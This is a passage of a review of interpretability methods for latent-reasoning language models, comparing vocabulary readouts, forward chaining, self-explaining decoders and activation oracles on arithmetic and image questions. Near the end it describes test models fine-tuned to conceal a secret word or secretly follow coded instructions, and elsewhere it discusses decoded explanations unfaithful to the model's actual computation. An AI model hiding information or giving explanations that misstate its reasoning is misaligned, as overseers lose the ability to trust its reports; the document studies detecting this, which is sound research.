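For Coconut on GPT-2, the strict search found the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems. Including alternative valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also accepting numbers from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and CODI on both base models, the strict search found a valid trace in 8% to 17% of correctly answered problems, and accepting numbers from the question raised this to between 65% and 71%. These three models seem to keep results in their latent thoughts but not operands.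 That would make sense, since the question stays available through attention and the models don't have to copy numbers from it.

Two comparisons suggest that these matches aren't luck. When the models answered wrongly, the looser search found a valid trace only 24% to 36% of the time. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the search to look for five random traces from other problems with the same number of steps, it found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

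Both comparisons are easier to pass than they look because the search starts at the answer position. A trace from another problem usually ends in a different number, so it will often fail there before the search reaches any latent thought. Its operands are also unlikely to occur in the question. A harder test would use wrong traces that are built from the question's own numbers and still end in the right answer. About half of the wrong answers also failed at the first step, whatever their latent thoughts contained, because the correct answer was in the top ten at the answer position for only 46.5% to 56.0% of them. The difference in content between right and wrong answers is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures imply.

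The search still gives useful results on individual errors. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100. The right answer is 100−40=60, but Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140. In its readouts, 40 ranked first at an early position and 140 ranked first at a later one, while 60 ranked sixth where the model gave its answer. The multiplication was right, but the model apparently then added the $40 to the $100 instead of subtracting it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that it treated Bailey as losing $5 a week. Someone trying to fix the model would learn more from these readouts than from the answer alone.

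#### Why the search misses some traces

When the search failed on a correct answer, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for signs that the model had solved the problem in an unreadable way, but the cases they describe have more ordinary explanations. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace for the total includes 36+40=76 as a separate step. Coconut's readouts contain 36, 46 and the answer, 122, but not 76, which fits a shorter solution that adds all three people's crabs at once. The list of alternative solutions didn't include this one because every alternative has the same number of steps as the original.

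Another problem requires 6+15=21 and then 21×4=84. Coconut answered correctly, but 21 never appeared in the readouts. The model may have combined the two steps, or it may have encoded 21 in a form that the projection garbled, since 210 and 2100 did appear.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue from such cases that their percentages are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. This is reasonable where the search was too rigid, but the search is also lenient in places. GPT-2's vocabulary splits some numbers into several tokens, and the search accepts the first nonzero piece as a match for the whole number. A 5 can therefore match 0.5, which can lead the search to count a trace that isn't there.

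The looser search found longer solutions much less often. For Coconut on GPT-2, it succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2, on 85% and 20%. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a dataset where each problem has only one valid chain of steps. It found CODI's intermediate results on short chains, but it did not find the middle ones on longer chains, and the model computed the last step only when it gave the answer. The paper describes a change from step-by-step computation to compressed or shortcut strategies. If that's right, some traces are missing in longer problems because the model didn't follow those steps.

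### Proposing steps and checking them

The backtracking search requires the solution in advance, so it can't reveal what a model did on a new problem. It also can't reconstruct mistaken reasoning that isn't in any list of valid solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, starts from the readouts alone.

At each latent position, forward chaining takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then tries the four arithmetic operations on two or three operands and keeps every combination that gives this result. The operands can come from the question, from earlier results or from the top tokens at a nearby earlier position. In Carmen's problem, a readout of 40 would yield both 5×8 and 10×3+10 as candidates, since the arithmetic doesn't rule out using the 10 twice.

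To choose between candidates, the method edits the question and reads the latent thoughts again. For example, Carmen's 8 sudokus might become 7. If the position that gave 40 holds the time spent on sudokus, it should now give 35, and the position or answer that gave 70 should give 65. If the model instead calculated 40 as 10×3+10, the position that gave 40 should still do so. The method tests each candidate with three such edits, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe report results for requiring one, two or all three to produce the predicted number. The method then works backward from the answer to assemble the steps into a trace, which counts as verified only if every step passes.

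In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the total is (22+17)×10=390. CODI on Llama-3.2-1B had 17 as its top number at h₂, and forward chaining gave two ways to reach it: 22−5 and 5+22−10.

| Edit to the question | Prediction from 22−5 | Prediction from 5+22−10 | Readout at h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
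| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The readouts match 22−5 every time. For that candidate, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the last edit with one that changed 22 to 21, since a fair test has to change one of the step's own operands. The readout was 16, as predicted. The wrong candidate also passes on one of the three edits, so the loosest standard would accept it.

After the edit from 5 to 6, the correct total is (22+16)×10=380, but the model output 400. At h₄, where the sum of the two friends' medals normally appears, the top number was 40 and the correct 38 came second. Multiplying 40 by 10 would give the model's wrong answer. One example can't show that the 40 caused the 400, but a readout unconnected with the computation would be unlikely to match the error so closely.

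Forward chaining needs each number to be unique and to fit in one token, so it could be used on only 460 of the 1,319 test problems. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, it found and verified a full trace in 93% of cases when one of three edits had to succeed, 84% when two had to, and 67% when all three had to. The 67% figure is the most informative because a wrong step can easily pass a single edit. But requiring all three edits to succeed may reject some correct steps, because a small change to a question can lead the model to miscalculate or to solve the problem in a different order.

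The method found verified traces far less often for incorrect answers than for correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's explanation is that the model skips one or more steps in these problems, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. A missing trace could therefore serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable. The method would help less with finding the cause of an error, since it is least likely to recover a trace when the answer is wrong.

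The results also depended on the model. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B changed CODI's share of verified traces by no more than 8 points, but cut Coconut's by as much as 49. The reason isn't clear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version of Coconut on Llama was 9.6 points less accurate than the published one, and it also lost the least accuracy when they replaced its latent thoughts with averages. Perhaps it computed less in its latent thoughts, which would leave less to read there. Still, the drop means that a larger Coconut model can be much harder to read than a smaller one trained by the same general method.

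### The same values in the same places

An earlier study of CODI, *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025), reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. It trained CODI on Llama-3.2-1B and gave it 1,000 problems built from 20 templates. Each problem had three steps, so a solver had to find two intermediate results before the answer.

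In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3+5=8, 8×2=16 and 8+16=24. Vocabulary projection showed 8 strongly at the third latent vector (h₂ in the numbering used above) and 16 strongly at the fifth (h₄). Dilgren and Wiegreffe's separately trained CODI model had 17 and 39 at the same positions in the problem about Ali's medals. Most of the other top tokens in the team problem had low probabilities and no obvious meaning.

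This pattern held across the templates. The intermediate results had high probabilities at their usual positions even when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that many errors happened in the last step. The final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to training, because the solutions given to the teacher leave out the final step.

To test whether these values affected the model's answers, the team also overwrote the vectors. When they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. When the average came from problems with different values, accuracy fell notably. At the other positions, neither replacement made a difference. Most of what the model needed from the third and fifth vectors therefore seems to be the intermediate value.

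A further test changed only the fifth vector to see whether the model would give a specific new answer. In the team problem, for example, replacing the stored 16 with a stored 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. Across the templates, the model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, so the effect wasn't just disruption, but it still didn't give that answer very often. Cywinski and colleagues note that the question still implies the original answer, and they found that the model can partly work out both the intermediate results and the answer while processing the question.

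To test the latent vectors without that help, they blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal activations over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values didn't help. The readable values therefore contribute to the answer, but on most problems the model also needs something else from the question. Some of that may simply be a number that the last step uses for the first time.

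Other training methods can produce similar readouts. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains GPT-2 with PMPS, which guides the latent states using a teacher's internal representations of a written solution, without specifying which words they should encode. In a problem about sheep, two of the six states gave high probability to 80 and 160, both intermediate results in the reference solution. In a problem about a dance class, the same two positions gave 33 and 495. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the readout works. Cywinski and colleagues also describe the results of *Scratchpad Thinking*, a study of CODI on GPT-2 that appeared while they were doing their own, as largely consistent with theirs.

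Latent reasoning models don't all arrange their steps in the same way. *Scratchpad Thinking* describes CODI as alternating between positions that hold operands and positions that compute with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a roughly similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut, and the alternation was less clear on Llama. A person therefore can't apply a rule such as "the third vector holds the first result" to every latent reasoning model.

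### Comparing latent thoughts with written steps

Vocabulary projection can miss information that doesn't correspond to any single token. Chang and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing whether latent thoughts resemble the hidden states of a model that writes out its solution. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than GPT-2, and used 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set for the comparison.

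They represented each written step by the final-layer hidden state at its end. For the same step in the latent model, they averaged a small block of neighboring latent thoughts, matched to the step by a rule of thumb. They then compared the two sets of vectors in several ways.

The structural probe asks whether the two sets have a similar shape. If two problems have similar vectors for a written step, do they also have similar vectors for the corresponding latent thoughts? Chang and colleagues measured this with linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

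CKA(Z, C) = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ · ‖CᵀC‖)

The rows of Z are the averaged latent thoughts and the rows of C are the written-step vectors, with each set's average subtracted. The double bars mean a matrix's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets have the same shape apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

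Chang and colleagues report strong alignment but give no baseline. They computed the alignment score on batches of 64 steps, while each vector in their 8-billion-parameter models has 4,096 numbers. With so few examples and so many dimensions, even two sets of unrelated random vectors would score close to 1, because random vectors in a very large space are all about equally far apart. Real hidden states are less spread out than random ones, which should reduce the problem, but a high score is still hard to interpret without knowing what mismatched steps would have scored.

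The pointwise probe is more specific. It trains a linear map f to turn each averaged latent thought into the vector for the matching written step, by minimizing

1 − cos(f(z), c)

where z is the latent average and c is the written-step vector. With the map, the cosine similarity was 0.61 higher than it was when the team compared the vectors directly. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, this is a large improvement, and it shows that a simple transformation can bring the two kinds of vector much closer together.

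It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from information about individual steps. Hidden states at the ends of written steps probably have a lot in common, whatever the problem, so a map that always produced their average might also do well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the map has about 17 million weights, more than enough to memorize steps from 1,000 problems. Comparing the results with those for deliberately mismatched steps, on problems not used to train the map, would distinguish these possibilities.

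Chang and colleagues also applied vocabulary projection to the averaged thoughts. The top token matched the written step 38% of the time, far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. This is useful evidence from larger models, but tokens such as an equals sign appear in many steps and would be easy to match.

Based on these probes, their paper calls latent thoughts "faithful" encodings of the reasoning process. The probes show that information about written steps is decodable from the latent thoughts. The team also edited the thoughts in separate experiments, which give more direct evidence about whether the model uses that information.

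### What the readouts leave out

The evidence for readable steps is much weaker for the operations that connect intermediate results than for the results themselves. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found an operator such as × or + in the readouts, so both of their methods have to supply it. When the methods print 5×8=40 for Carmen, the 40 may be the only part that came from the latent thoughts. In forward chaining, the edits give some evidence for the rest of the equation, but the program selects the operation from a list of four that the researchers wrote in advance.

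This works because school arithmetic has so few operations. Forward chaining also requires each step to have a single definite result and to depend, directly or through earlier steps, on a number in the question. It can't verify a step that relies entirely on outside knowledge, such as multiplying 7 days by 24 hours when the question mentions neither number. If every step in a logic puzzle results in "true" or "false", many steps will give the same readout and be hard to tell apart with an edit.

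*LatentRAG* (2026) gives an example of readouts outside arithmetic. Its model answers questions by searching for documents, and it produces latent tokens for its thoughts and search queries. The top words for the first step's tokens were closely related to the first query. In later steps, they moved toward the second query and then the final answer, even though training didn't explicitly push the tokens toward the vocabulary. A reader could follow the topic at each step but would still have to guess why one topic led to the next, because a list of related words doesn't show an inference the way a number and two operands do.

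Dilgren and Wiegreffe call a trace recovered by forward chaining a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, but they don't claim that the model used it. Their edits to the questions give the hypothesis some support. However, an edit changes everything that depends on the edited number, including values the model may compute and never use. Carmen's 40 could correctly become 35 even if the model calculated her total another way. Cywinski and colleagues' replacement experiments help show whether CODI uses the values that can be read from it, but only on short problems with a fixed structure. Such evidence is especially important because Aswal and colleagues found similar readable patterns in comparison models that lacked the latent feedback supposed to produce them.

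Cywinski and colleagues share Dilgren and Wiegreffe's concern that training on written solutions may have made these models unusually easy to read. CODI learns to reason in vectors while learning to reason in words, so it may do both in similar ways. They expect that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to imitate, could develop more alien representations and make vocabulary projection less effective. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite work on recurrent-depth models that found the readouts became less meaningful as the number of loops increased.

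## The view that a model must be trained to explain its latent steps

Vocabulary projection can show that a latent thought contains a 40, but someone still has to work out that the 40 came from 5×8. The designers of several newer models think this falls well short of an explanation. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, object that matching thoughts to their nearest words explains one token at a time and is hard for people to read. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, call such readouts fragments and say that assembling them into a whole solution requires searching over candidates. Both groups want training to shape the latent thoughts so that a decoder can turn them into complete explanations.

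Zhao and colleagues' second reason is that explanations provide a training target for latent thoughts. A model that writes its steps can learn from steps that people have written, but nobody knows what the correct third latent thought for a problem looks like. If the latent thoughts have to decode into a known solution, the model can learn from that solution's text. Learning to explain should then make the model better at reasoning too, which experiments can check.

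### One model that reasons and explains

Zhao and colleagues call their method Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning, or SELR. It produces latent thoughts in the same way as Coconut. The same network then uses the thoughts in two separate passes. In the answer pass, it sees the question and the thoughts, and gives the answer. In the decoding pass, it sees the thoughts and an instruction to write out the reasoning, but not the question. Each pass has its own loss:

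L_answer = −(1/|a|) · log p(a | x, z₁, …, z_K)

L_chain = −(1/|s|) · log p(s | instruction, z₁, …, z_K)

Here x is the question, z₁ to z_K are the latent thoughts, a is the correct answer and s is the written solution. The bars denote length in tokens, so each loss is a per-token average. It shrinks as the network gives the correct text a higher probability. The simplest version of SELR minimizes the sum of the two losses.

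A stricter alternative to the full-chain loss is the single-step loss, which decodes one thought at a time:

L_step = −(1/|sᵢ|) · log p(sᵢ | instruction, zᵢ)

In Walt's problem, the second thought alone would have to yield 4+24=28. This loss requires exactly one thought per written step, and training samples one step of each solution at a time. On arithmetic, SELR did best when each step was twice as likely to be sampled as the one before, which gives Walt's three equations probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sampling the steps equally lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 42.5% to 37.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit of favoring later steps to the last steps being harder.

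In the full training recipe for arithmetic, the model first trains with the single-step loss and one thought per equation, then with the full-chain loss and six thoughts for every question. The second stage doesn't require any thought to hold a particular equation, so a person who decodes the finished model's thoughts gets a whole solution but can't tell which thought corresponds to which line.

With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, SELR answered 42.5% of GSM8k questions correctly. Coconut reached 30.8% after the same number of passes through the training data, and a model that wrote out its steps reached 64.1%. The text losses seem to help reasoning a little. Removing the full-chain loss from the simplest version lowered its GSM8k score only from 35.0% to 34.0%, but lowered its scores on two other sets of word problems by about six points each. Removing the single-step loss from the full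 recipe lowered the GSM8k score to 38.0%.

CODI, which doesn't use such text targets, scored higher than SELR, reaching 55.6% with a base model of the same size. Zhao and colleagues left CODI out of their comparison because it has no mechanism for explaining its thoughts. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing explanations, but SELR's lead over Coconut is then poor evidence that text targets are the best way to train latent reasoning.

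### What the decoder can see

The question is hidden from the decoding pass. The network is a language model that can learn to solve most GSM8k problems in writing, so if the question were available during decoding, it could solve the problem again from scratch and might produce a correct solution that did not depend on the latent thoughts. With the question hidden, the 41 in 41−28=13 has to come from the thoughts.

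This also makes the thoughts store more information than the model needs to answer the question. Most of the Coconut and CODI models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied seemed to leave operands in the question, but SELR's thoughts have to store them for the decoding pass.

An earlier system, Heima, gives its decoders the question. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed it for questions about images in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*. (This Shen is not one of the Shens who worked on CODI and the Implicit ReasoNet.) Each of Heima's training examples includes a written summary of the question, a caption for the image, and the reasoning itself. Heima learns in stages to replace each of these parts with a single special token. Each token is the same for every question, but its final hidden state varies with the input.

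Shen and colleagues then freeze this model and train a separate language model for each part to turn its hidden state back into the original text. They also give these decoders the question, arguing that a hidden state alone isn't enough to guide the writing. The decoders never see the image. In one example, the question asks for a car's brand, and the decoders describe a black sports car and name BMW. The question doesn't mention the brand, so unless the decoders guessed it, it came from the hidden states. A decoded summary is much weaker evidence of what the hidden states contain, because it only restates the question the decoder was given.

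Unlike SELR, Heima freezes the model, so its decoders can't change the hidden states and can only decode what the model already stored there. This advantage makes them resemble a measuring instrument, and the 2026 version of *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* uses them as one. It renames the decoder an "interpreter", uses it to examine how much information is missing after compression, and concludes that the gap is minimal.

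Direct comparisons with the reference text give weaker results. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of SELR on the same kind of image questions, using a 3-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how closely the decoded text matched the reference. Heima scored 4.1 for summaries, 2.7 for captions and 3.2 for reasoning. The best SELR versions scored 4.3, 3.3 and 3.4. On this scale, a 3 means the texts share key elements but differ clearly, for example through factual errors, and a 4 means they differ only slightly. Typical decoded reasoning therefore still differs noticeably from the reference.

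SELR's advantage is also uneven. On BLEU-4, which measures matching word sequences, its captions scored about 18 to Heima's 13, but both scored about 11 on reasoning. On ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, Heima's reasoning text was slightly closer to the reference. Still, SELR used only the model that did the reasoning, and it matched or beat three separate decoders with 8 billion parameters each. Zhao and colleagues report these scores for image questions but not for GSM8k, where it would have been easier to check whether the decoded numbers were right.

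### Building thoughts out of written solutions

Two other methods build a way to recover text before any latent reasoning takes place. They compress written solutions into short codes, train a decoder to restore the text, and only then teach a model to produce such codes from a question.

Ouali and colleagues call their version Flow-based Latent Reasoning, or FLaRe. In slightly simplified form, it works as follows.

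1. **Compress.** An encoder reads a solution written as bare equations and turns it into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A decoder learns to write the equations back from this code alone. Given the question as well, it also learns to write the solution in sentences. Both are then frozen.

2. **Learn to remove noise.** Training mixes the code z of a correct solution with random noise ε, in a proportion set by t: zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tz. A language model sees the question and the mixture, and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the code.

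3. **Think.** A new question comes without a solution to encode, so the model starts from pure noise. It predicts a direction v, moves a short way along it, z ← z + v/S, and repeats this S times, usually 20.

4. **Answer.** The same language model reads the question and the finished code, and gives the answer. The decoder plays no part in this, but can print the code as text afterwards.

Ouali and colleagues found that more exact reconstruction of solutions did not mean better reasoning. They trained 66 autoencoders (pairs of encoder and decoder) with different settings. For each autoencoder, they measured how often it reproduced an unseen solution word for word, and how often a reasoning model trained on it generated codes that decoded to the right answer. The correlation between the two rates was −0.12. For instance, enlarging the code from 8 vectors to 32 raised exact reconstruction from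 96.8% to 99.4%, but the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%.

Ouali and colleagues' explanation is that the reasoning model has to build the whole code from the question, so it must get every preserved detail right. To make the codes less precise, they replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones, and added noise to the codes and blanked out parts of them before decoding. Neighboring codes then tended to decode to the same solution, so a thought close to the right code was good enough. Exact reconstruction fell from 99.8% to 96.8%, but accuracy rose from 43.8% to 47.1%.

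A high reconstruction score shows that the decoder can translate codes made from known solutions, but not that it can translate the codes a model generates as its own thoughts. A decoder that has learned to write tidy solutions from damaged codes may also turn a flawed thought into a tidy solution. Ouali and colleagues acknowledge that decoding hides some of the mismatch between the two kinds of code.

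FLaRe's second round of training uses 100,000 new questions that have answers but no written solutions. The model generates eight codes for each question, the decoder writes each one out as a solution, and a program keeps the distinct solutions that end in the right answer. These become new training targets, alongside a loss that trains the whole process to give correct answers. GSM8k accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1%. Because the program checks only the final answer, a faulty derivation that ends in the right number also becomes a target.

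Ouali and colleagues checked whether the decoded text contained every result in the reference solution, in order, and found that it did for 49% of GSM8k questions. For CODI and Coconut, they read the top-ranked token of each latent thought and found the results in order for 39% and 19% of questions, respectively. Reading only the top token is stricter on those two models than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search through the top ten, but the test is also strict on FLaRe, whose decoder must print each number in full. The improvement over CODI is fairly modest for a decoder with 3 billion parameters. The bigger benefit is that the decoder writes whole equations, not just results.

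#### Codes that work like words

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replace latent vectors with a fixed set of 10,000 codes. (Chang also led the study that compared latent thoughts with the hidden states of written steps.) They argue that vectors are hard to train because they have no fixed reference points of the kind that words provide. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, or DLR, begins by turning each written solution into an image of the text. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents, compresses the image into a few vectors, and each vector h is replaced by the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

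code(h) = argminₖ ‖h − cₖ‖

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the entries. The codes join the language model's vocabulary, and it learns to write a few of them before the answer, just as it would write words. On GSM8k, six or seven codes take the place of about 120 tokens of written reasoning.

A separate decoder translates the codes into text without seeing the question. The decoder trains alongside the reasoning model as that model learns to write codes, but its errors are kept from changing the reasoning model. The final stage, reinforcement learning, removes this separation. Another language model tries to answer the question with the help of the decoded text, and the reasoning model receives a reward if it succeeds. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, this reward raised GSM8k accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%. The reward is a loose check on the text, however, because the other model also sees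 the question and may answer correctly despite a poor explanation.

The decoded text often has the right numbers but gets other details of the problem wrong. When a problem asks how many meters James runs if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the decoder writes that he runs 180 miles, then 540 miles. In another problem, it changes Eliza to Ethan and overtime pay to "extra comic pays". When two people share nine pizzas of ten slices each, the decoder correctly arrives at 45 but concludes that there were 45 people at the party.

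Chang and colleagues consider these slips inconsequential because the codes naturally drop details that don't affect the answer. That is fair for names, but a person checking the pizza solution needs to know what the 45 refers to, and the explanation gets this wrong.

Such inventions result from hiding the question, since the decoder has to fill in any names and units that the codes leave out. FLaRe's decoder receives the question when it writes sentences, which supplies the names but also means it could solve the problem itself. Its equations avoid both problems but don't state what each number stands for.

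A more serious fault appears in one of DLR's published examples, where the decoded explanation doesn't lead to the model's correct answer. In the problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers that the tree takes one year to start earning money. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, multiplies that by 12, and never compares earnings with costs. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in reconstructing large numbers. Noise could explain why 90 appears in place of the number of lemons, but not the 12 or the missing comparison.

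### What readable thoughts cost

All four methods lose some accuracy compared with writing the steps, except for SELR on image questions.

| Method | What the decoder reads | What does the decoding | Training material | Accuracy (written reasoning in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heima | One hidden state per part, plus the question | A separate language model for each part | Image questions with three-part written reasoning | 60.9% (61.3%), average of six image tests |
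| SELR | Six latent thoughts | The reasoning model itself | Written solutions | 42.5% (64.1%) on GSM8k |
| FLaRe | A code of eight vectors, plus the question when writing sentences | A frozen decoder | Solutions in equations and sentences, then questions with answers only | 59.1% (62.5%) on GSM8k |
| DLR | Six or seven discrete codes | A separate decoder built for reading documents | Written solutions turned into images, then rewards | 43.4% (54.1%) on GSM8k |

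All the GSM8k results are for Llama-3.2-1B, but the groups trained their comparison models differently, so accuracy with written reasoning ranges from 54.1% to 64.1%. FLaRe's gap is small partly because it was trained on more data. Its training included the 100,000 new questions and 216,000 additional solutions written by a larger model, while the model that wrote its steps had only the standard training set.

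DLR's reported lead over other latent methods is also doubtful. Chang and colleagues list CODI at 13.3% with this base model, a figure they took from earlier work. When Ouali and colleagues ran the weights that CODI's designers released, they got 55.6%, above DLR's 43.4%.

The image results in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, who retrained Heima on the same base model as SELR. SELR averaged between 63.3% and 63.7% on the six tests, higher than the model trained to write its steps. The base model averaged 62.9% before any of this training. Learning to write long explanations had made it slightly worse, so we can learn little from these tests about how well latent thoughts can replace useful reasoning.

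FLaRe's headline result is that it reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. This result comes from a fast setting with only two steps of noise removal, which scored 57.4% and took 68 milliseconds per question. The comparison model, released by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, wrote out its steps, scored 59.3% and took 267 milliseconds. Ouali and colleagues' own written-reasoning model scored 62.5%, and the fast setting reached 92% of that accuracy.

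The time also excludes producing the explanation. Generating a thought in 20 steps and then decoding it took 959 milliseconds, more than three times as long as writing out the reasoning. FLaRe therefore saves time only if people decode few of its thoughts, for instance those behind answers that look suspicious.

FLaRe's explanations are worst at its fastest settings. After a single step of noise removal, the model already answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but its decoded text reached the right answer only 36.6% of the time. After 20 steps, the model's accuracy was 59.1% and the decoded text's was 62.6%. Ouali and colleagues attribute this to training, which taught the model to answer from rough thoughts. If so, most of the refinement that makes a thought readable contributes very little to the answer.

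### Would the decoder write the same solution anyway?

The central objection to all these methods is that the decoder learns to write the expected solution, whatever the model did. Each decoder trains on reference solutions, and its loss measures only how well its text matches them, not whether the text describes the computation behind the answer. A latent thought could contain a solution that the decoder can extract, while the answer depends on other information in the thought or on the question alone.

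Zhao and colleagues give an example from SELR in which the model must work out how long a return trip takes. Tom sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded steps, 4−1=3, 3×10=30 and 30/6=5, are all correct, but the model answered 2. The researchers conclude that the decoded steps were not how the model actually reached its answer.

FLaRe has the same problem on a larger scale. With 20 steps, its decoded text is right 3.5 percentage points more often than its answers, so on at least 3.5% of questions the text reaches the right result while the model answers incorrectly. Such explanations don't help readers find the mistake. Coconut's cruder readouts did better in the problem about Bailey's savings, where the incorrect value 140 was visible in a latent thought.

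One of the designers' replies is that hiding the question from the decoder forces its text to come from the latent thoughts. This rules out a decoder that ignores the thoughts and solves the problem again, but it doesn't show that the answer comes from the same content as the text, because the answer pass can still see the question.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that SELR's explanations are naturally aligned with its reasoning because one network produces both. This is a weak argument, since the same network can do different things with different inputs. Ordinary language models also use a single network for their written reasoning and their answers, yet the reasoning is often unfaithful. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues write more cautiously that "self-explainable" should mean that the thoughts can be decoded and show some signs of faithfulness, with no guarantee of full transparency.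 The plain-language summary of *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* goes further and promises "a window into how the model actually reached its conclusion".

Their best reply is that researchers must be able to decode a model's thoughts before they can test whether the decoded text is faithful. They also claim that earlier latent models can't be decoded at all. That is too strong, because Cywinski and colleagues read and tested CODI's intermediate results without a trained decoder.

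Ouali and colleagues can argue differently, because FLaRe's thoughts are meant to be compressed solutions from the start. They still have to show that the model uses these thoughts to answer. When they gave the model a thought generated for a slightly different question, its answer followed the values decoded from that thought much more often than with CODI or Coconut, but in fewer than half of the cases.

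DLR's sprint problem is a small piece of evidence that its decoder doesn't just reproduce the reference solution. The reference counts nine sprints and multiplies by 60 meters, while the decoded text calculates 180 meters per day and multiplies by three. Both methods are valid, so the codes may well have specified which one the decoder wrote. The example doesn't show whether the model used that method to reach 540.

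All four methods also depend on many written solutions, from about 100,000 for the image models to roughly a million for DLR's codebook. If a model developed its own way of reasoning without solutions to imitate, nobody would have the correct text to train such a decoder on.

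## The view that a separate model can learn to describe internal states

Other researchers try to explain models that were not trained to explain themselves, without using written solutions. They have a second language model describe the first model's hidden states, usually called activations, in ordinary sentences.

A separate model trained to describe internal states could explain how intermediate results connect, whereas vocabulary projection leaves readers to work that out themselves. People could also ask it different questions without building a new tool for each one. Most of the work so far concerns ordinary language models, but the same methods could in principle be applied to latent reasoning.

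### From borrowed prompts to trained describers

The first versions, Patchscopes and SelfIE, date from 2024 and need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on some text, copies the hidden state at the last token, and inserts it into a second run with a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". If the copied state represents Paris, the second run should complete the sentence with "Paris".

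LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the describer on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know. For instance, they might instruct an assistant to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the describer to answer questions about how the assistant speaks.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the describer predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations it receives. Any text can supply examples of the prediction task, so nobody has to write answers for it. They call the resulting describer an activation oracle. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the method adds the activation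 v to the oracle's own hidden state h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. The formula gives the activation the same length as the state it joins, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers.

The main tests used models that concealed information. In one, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, a Llama model secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four such tests, the oracle matched or beat every earlier method that used the model's internals, although it was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

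These are respectable results, but a secret word that a model retains throughout a conversation is easier to detect than a chain of inferences. The oracle is also often wrong, and nobody trained it to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers and vagueness among the method's problems. The paper proposes, among other remedies, better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

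### Describing an activation so that another network can rebuild it

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by testing whether a description contains enough information to reproduce the activation. Unlike FLaRe's autoencoder, theirs starts and ends with a vector:

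1. **Describe.** A copy of the model under study receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a short text about it.
2. **Rebuild.** A second copy, cut off at the layer h came from, reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ.
3. **Compare.** Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The second copy learns to predict the activation, and the describer earns a higher reward when the error is smaller.

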